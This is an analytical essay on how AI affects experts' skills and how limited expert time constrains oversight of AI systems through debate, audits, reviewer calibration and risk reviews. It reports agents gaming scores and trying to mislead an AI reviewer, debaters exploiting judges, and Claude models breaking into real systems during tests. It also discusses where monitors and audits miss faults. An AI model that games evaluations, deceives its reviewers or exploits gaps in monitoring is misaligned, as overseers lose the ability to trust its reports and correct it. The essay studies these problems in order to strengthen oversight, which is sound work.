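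Because the assistant was assigned at random, the overall gap is good evidence that it reduced learning in this setting. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what people would remember months later. It also doesn't show whether experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. The instruction to finish as fast as possible may also have discouraged people from stopping to learn.

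### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues argue that when AI takes over junior work, newcomers lose the practice that would have made them experts. They call this the *missing junior loop*. In their model, people gain experience at the rate

learning speed × study^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1 − γ)

while some of their existing experience fades. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the relative importance of theory, and σ, also between 0 and 1, is how close simulated practice comes to the real thing.

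Suppose theory and practice matter equally, so that γ is ½, and a junior spends 4 hours a week studying and 9 hours on routine work. With a learning speed of 1, the weekly gain is √(4 × 9), or 6. If AI takes over 8 of the 9 hours, the gain falls to √(4 × 1), or 2. To get back to 6, the junior would have to study for 36 hours a week or practice for 16 hours a week on a simulator half as good as real work.

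The equation leaves out what juniors learn by reviewing AI's work, so it may overstate the loss of expertise. Someone who finds out why a program fails surely learns something. But Catalini and colleagues add that experts' corrections become training data for AI systems, which could make a long apprenticeship look like a poor investment.

Some evidence suggests that demand for entry-level workers is falling. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This fits the concern that AI is replacing the junior jobs in which people become experts, but other changes in the technology industry may have contributed, and payroll records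 don't show how much the remaining juniors learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar limit in data on AI use, which mostly show people using skills they already have. It does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale.

Open-source projects recruit future maintainers partly through Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting that route and makes mentors more important. AI also makes promising newcomers harder to identify, because two people can submit equally good AI-assisted work when only one of them understands it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces and matched them to entrants in two supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds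 admit people who use AI to support practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. A project choosing a new maintainer could likewise ask candidates to review some code without AI.

### Simulators and AI tutors

Live work can be a poor way to learn error detection. If one specification in 100 is faulty, a trainee who reads 15 a week will see about eight faulty ones a year, and may never learn which ones they missed. At the same pace, a practice set in which half are faulty provides about that many in a week, with immediate feedback. AI can produce such exercises cheaply, and Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to help people reach mastery sooner than traditional education or on-the-job training does. Evidence from medicine gives this some support. Gan and Gan note that simulation with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical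 training has.

A good AI tutor can also speed up learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues randomly assigned the order in which Harvard physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But the tutor's design matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave secondary-school students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice, then took it away. They scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, but did not produce better exam results than ordinary practice.

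Evidence from working professionals is more limited. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers. They described learning new skills with AI, and about 37% were taking on work that had been beyond them. But people can feel more capable with AI even if they couldn't do the work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors showed no lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients.

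Bainbridge pointed out that simulators are limited because nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. A trainee might become excellent at spotting postconditions that accept an empty list and still miss a new kind of error. Simulators can teach general strategies, such as looking for the least a program could do and still pass, but trainees probably also need real work to learn what the exercises leave out.

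### Practice requirements for reactor operators and pilots

Nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots in the United States already have to practise regularly. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in that role every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take a yearly operating test and practise responding to abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots can't fly passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

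These rules show that an industry can require regular practice and still function. They are weaker evidence that the required amount is enough, because they count shifts and landings rather than the errors people can detect. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

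Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to expert review. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without AI and take regular tests on cases with known answers, and anyone who fell below the minimum would return under supervision. A reviewer who examined 20 changes a quarter without AI, at half an hour each, would spend only ten hours, or about 2% of a full-time job.

Reviewers could test their unaided skill on real work by recording their findings before they see the AI reviewer's comments. The work would still get both reviews, and the team would learn what each one missed. But reviewers who expect AI to check the work afterwards may detect less, as doctors reading breast scans did in an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The regular test should therefore use practice cases that AI won't review afterwards.

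Some teams build practice into their work. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, several engineers sometimes sit together and direct an AI system as it writes code. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the company, says in LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) that this gives them a shared understanding of the code. Working this way takes more people's time at the start, but a junior engineer in the room can hear why a senior one rejects a suggestion.

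### A study that could settle the matter

Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order to find out whether it erodes skill. Every team would eventually get the tool, but until then researchers could compare teams that have it with similar teams still waiting. They would test everyone's unaided detection before the tool arrived and at intervals afterwards, and record how much practice each person got. Random order would make it unlikely that a change in the work or the season, like the one in Poland, affected only the teams with the tool.

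The study would have to be large or long. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items measures one person's skill with a standard error of about 0.8 on Gan and Gan's scale. Someone with a skill of 2.46 who stopped practising would lose only 0.37 over one period, too little for such a test to detect, but about 1.4 over five periods.

Researchers could also randomly assign some of the teams using the tool to extra training. If those teams kept their skill while the others' declined, this would show that training works, and researchers could judge from its cost whether it was practical. If all the teams kept their skill despite less practice, the concern would be misplaced for that kind of work. A large software company could start such a study when it next introduces an AI reviewer, testing its staff with planted faults.

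## What scarce expert time means for overseeing AI systems

A maintainer who wrongly accepts a change has one bad change to undo. Mistakes by people who supervise AI systems can spread further, because companies use their judgments to train the systems, which may then learn to produce more of whatever fooled the supervisors. The main proposals for scalable oversight differ in what people judge.

### Human feedback and AI-written critiques

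In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the AI system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts the number of human comparisons used in training Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, at over 1.4 million. At a minute each, these would take about 23,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work. If each one took an expert twenty minutes, they would take about 260 years.

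Tiredness and deference in raters affect the reward model differently. Suppose one answer in each pair is clearly better, but tired raters pick at random a fifth of the time. They still choose the better answer in 90% of comparisons, so the reward model can learn the right preference given enough comparisons. But if raters trust whichever answer sounds more confident, more comparisons only train the reward model to favour confidence.

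AI-written critiques can make each judgment easier. A model lists possible faults in an answer, and a person decides whether each one is real and whether it matters. Suppose checking an answer from scratch takes twenty minutes and checking a possible fault takes two. For 1,000 answers with three possible faults each, critiques cut the total time from 333 hours to 100, although the person makes three times as many decisions.

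In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer that didn't exist. They seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. A tired reviewer would let more false alarms through, and one who relied on the critic to find every fault would approve any answer it did not criticise.

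### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of human oversight in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In their design, called *sandwiching*, non-experts try to get reliable answers out of an AI system, and researchers use experts' answers only for scoring. People who could talk to an unreliable chatbot did better on difficult multiple-choice questions than the chatbot alone or people without it.

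In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

That strategy can beat both the person and the model even if the person can't spot any of the model's errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 65% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person answers 40 correctly and the model gets 39 of the other 60, for a total of 79, which is 14 more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, the total is 97 and the gain is only 2.

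Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with GPT-4. In one, 192 people answered questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually right. Half read arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. The arguments made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the other experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and half also got GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. The advice gave no overall advantage either, and both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

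Human review does better than accepting every answer only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right and reviewers correct 10 of its 25 errors, they must wrongly overrule fewer than 10 of its 75 right answers, or about 13%. If the model gets 95 right and reviewers still correct 40% of its errors, they fix only two, so they must wrongly overrule fewer than 2 of the 95, or about 2%. Reviewers of a better model therefore need to be much more selective about overruling it, which is hard for someone who knows less than the model does.

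### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. In the best case, debate greatly reduces how much the person has to check. If an argument has 1,024 steps and one is wrong, an opponent who can repeatedly identify which half of the remaining steps contains the error will leave the person a single step to judge after ten rounds. This fails if the opponent can tell that something is wrong but can't locate it, and a dishonest debater might deliberately construct an argument whose error is hard to locate.

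Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the latest large test with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 human decisions about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as whether a commercial market for supersonic aircraft already existed in the 1970s. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In a comparison called *consultancy*, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time.

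| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, tested on a related question after a debate | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Several judges with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows were statistically significant. But the judges in the first row began below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, so they would have gained nearly nine points just by dropping their old beliefs and guessing. The consultancy group could not have improved that way. After a debate, a single judge was still wrong more than 40% of the time. Voting was more accurate, but a panel of three uses three times as many hours per decision.

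Using AI judges instead of people saves those hours, but debate did not reliably make the AI judges more accurate. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges without giving them prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to produce training rewards, is more optimistic about weak judges. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

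Judges' mistakes matter more when developers use debate for training. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debaters could also learn to exploit a human judge who tired or deferred in predictable ways.

The goal of theoretical work on debate is to guarantee that a few human judgments will expose a false claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the harder case in which the person may make mistakes carrying out the check. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. Suppose these rates are 20% and 10%. A false claim then survives one check at most 30% of the time, and all three of three independent checks less than 3% of the time. But if each mistake led the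 person to reject a true claim, three checks would reject 27% of true claims. And if the person is tired or trusts the system too much, the mistakes won't be independent, so repeating the check will help less.

### Recursive assistance

A person could use AI helpers to judge work that is too long or difficult to judge alone. In *recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people train models to evaluate simple tasks. Those models then help people evaluate harder tasks, and people use those evaluations to train the next set of helpers.

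Suppose judging a large software project means judging ten components, each with ten parts. That takes 111 judgments: 100 of parts, ten of components and one of the whole. If AI helpers make the first 110, the person makes only the last one, but has to rely on the helpers' summaries. If each judgment has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 111 are right is only about 33%. Not every mistake would change the final verdict, but a person who sees only the summaries can't tell which ones did. Experts would therefore need to check samples of the helpers' judgments at every level.

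### How many audits it takes

Sampling has its own arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of an AI system's outputs that are faulty. If experts examine *n* outputs chosen at random, the chance that none of them is faulty is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So if the experts find no fault, they can say with 95% confidence that

fault rate < 3/*n*

To bound the fault rate at 1 in 10,000, experts need to complete 30,000 audits without finding a fault. At twenty minutes each, that takes 10,000 hours, or five to six years of full-time work. If the experts catch only half of the faults they read, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 6/*n*, where *n* is the number of audits, and they need twice as many audits.

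| Fault rate to rule out | Audits, if experts catch every fault | Hours | Hours, if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Experts may catch fewer than half of the faults that matter most. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that its automatic check had missed. At that rate, experts would need 200,000 hours to show that such faults occur at most once in 10,000 cases. A single confirmed fault would also raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the experts would need roughly 47,000 audits instead of 30,000.

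The calculation assumes that experts draw the sample at random from all the work they care about, that one fault doesn't make another more likely, and that they know how often they miss faults. If one badly worded instruction causes hundreds of faults, 30,000 outputs from a few projects provide much less information than 30,000 unrelated ones. The bound applies only to the system as it behaved when it produced the sample. A new model, or the same model if it behaves differently when it recognises a test, could have a much higher fault rate.

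### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 can be too high for a company that runs AI systems at scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

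The final search covered about 481 million transcripts. A program looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. People would have needed more than 3 million hours to read just the flagged transcripts, at twenty minutes per transcript.

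Random audits would have been almost useless here. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there could be 48,000 serious incidents among 481 million transcripts. If each of the four known incidents appeared in one transcript, a random sample of 30,000 would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including any of them.

But a targeted search finds only what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the run with the fourth incident. The company found them while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The second search used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, so the lack of further findings is reassuring only to the extent that Claude can recognise such misconduct.

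### Testing the reviewer instead of the work

Experts can measure that ability directly by using planted faults, and the same formula applies. If an AI reviewer finds all 300 planted faults, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The experts don't have to find the faults themselves, because they already know where the faults are.

Suppose experts also audit 300 of the AI author's outputs and find no faults, which puts the fault rate below 1%. If the AI reviewer misses at most 1% of faults, then at most 1 in 10,000 outputs has a fault that gets past it. The 300 audits take 100 hours. Even if each planted fault takes an hour to prepare, the total is 400 hours instead of 10,000. Confidence in the combined result is at least 90%, since either bound could be wrong.

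This saving depends on the planted faults being as hard for the AI reviewer to find as the real ones, which is doubtful if the reviewer shares the AI author's blind spots. If the reviewer missed half of the real faults, the combined bound would be 1 in 200. Experts could make the test more realistic by planting faults they have found in the AI author's work, but such faults are scarce when the author is good, and the test would still leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

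### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can also do some AI safety research. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on several public tests. Agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

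The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, and they also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, the best AI-generated method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents could also learn from about 150 attempts, whereas the researchers never saw how their ideas performed.

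Expert time spent suggesting methods also had little detectable benefit in the experiment. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

People still had to decide which behaviours counted as failures and how to measure them, and those decisions strongly affected the results. When agents worked to improve results on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. So Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each problem and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give.

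Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but a method could have harmed some other ability without the tests detecting it. And if a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test for it, the agents have no score to improve. Deciding what to measure is much like judging whether a formal specification is faithful.

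This arrangement saves reading time. The agents produced 1,601 methods, each with a short paper describing how it worked. At twenty minutes each, reading them all would take more than 530 hours, while reading only the best one for each of the ten problems would take a little over three. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts for cheating. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. People who read only the winners depend on that monitor to catch cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to cheat might manipulate the scores.

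In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than the 1.4 million comparisons used to train Llama 2-Chat. This suggests that people may soon spend less time comparing answers and more time designing and checking the tests that score them. It doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace human feedback, because the early version had already had some safety training and the score covered only the ten chosen problems.

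### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some claims about AI systems have no agreed test, so outside experts have to judge the whole argument for them. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low as of July. Experiments can help assess some of the argument's eight main claims, such as the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others, such as the claim that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, depend almost entirely on judgment.

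Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training could support that conclusion as strongly, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

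The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could find weaknesses in the argument but couldn't check it against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, though it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change.

The favourable conclusion rests mainly on the model's limited capabilities, so experts will have to reconsider it for each more capable model. It may hold only until the next release, whereas the approval of a mathematical theorem can last for decades.

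More access helps, but reviewers still have to use judgment. METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Other experts can't easily check METR's judgment without seeing the same evidence.

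Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Even a good score on a safety test may mean only that the model learned to do well on the test. If Cotra is right, the scarcest experts should spend some of their time working out what evidence would settle such claims, before many auditors start examining them.

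### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Under Article 14, the companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses by police and border authorities.

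Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

These articles set no standard for how long an overseer should spend on each case or how many faults they should be able to catch. Someone who handles 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to notice a missing document, but not to find out why a system ranked one job applicant below another. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also has no rules on how overseers are to stay competent when AI does the routine work, or on how to verify that they can manage when an automated part is unavailable.

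This flexibility is partly sensible, since a medical scanner and a recruitment tool need different kinds of oversight. But an organisation could appoint qualified people, give them a stop button and still have them approve nearly everything unread. Regulators could strengthen the duty by asking for results from tests in which overseers work at normal speed on cases with planted faults. A low detection rate would show that the oversight was ineffective, whatever the overseers' qualifications.

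### Where an expert hour does most

Experts who oversee AI systems can divide their time among several tasks, each with a different blind spot.

| Use of expert time | Most useful for | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reading specifications and choosing tests | Many results that share one precise goal | Anything the specification or test leaves out |
| Random audits | Estimating how common faults are, including unexpected kinds | Rare faults |
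| Deciding disputed cases | Finding faults quickly | Faults that every AI reviewer misses |
| Calibrating AI reviewers | Large amounts of similar work | New kinds of fault, or faults unlike the planted ones |

People disagree about how much specifications can cover. Miranda thinks mathematics could express the structure of most things people care about, even love. But nobody can yet formally state most of the claims in Anthropic's risk report. Where a precise statement exists, an hour spent on it can be worth more than any number of audits, because an error in it affects every result that relies on it.

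Experts can find individual faults efficiently by reading the outputs that AI reviewers disagree about. Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are faulty. Two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the faults and wrongly flag 1% of the sound outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about roughly 2,140 outputs, 180 of them faulty. Experts who read only those will find about one fault for every 12 outputs, compared with one in 100 if they choose at random, and both reviewers will miss only ten faults. But if the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the disputed outputs include only 90 faults, and both reviewers miss 55. The experts would see fewer faults among the disputed outputs and might conclude that the system was improving.

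Random audits can correct that impression, so they deserve some expert time even though they turn up fewer faults per hour. Experts also see ordinary work during these audits, which helps them invent realistic faults for calibration and keeps their skills in use.

A company has to repeat calibration whenever the AI author or reviewer changes substantially. If each round takes 400 hours of expert time and the company changes models every two months, it needs 2,400 hours a year, or a little more than one full-time expert. Most AI companies could afford that. Finding experts who can anticipate a new model's mistakes may be harder, particularly once the model's knowledge exceeds theirs.
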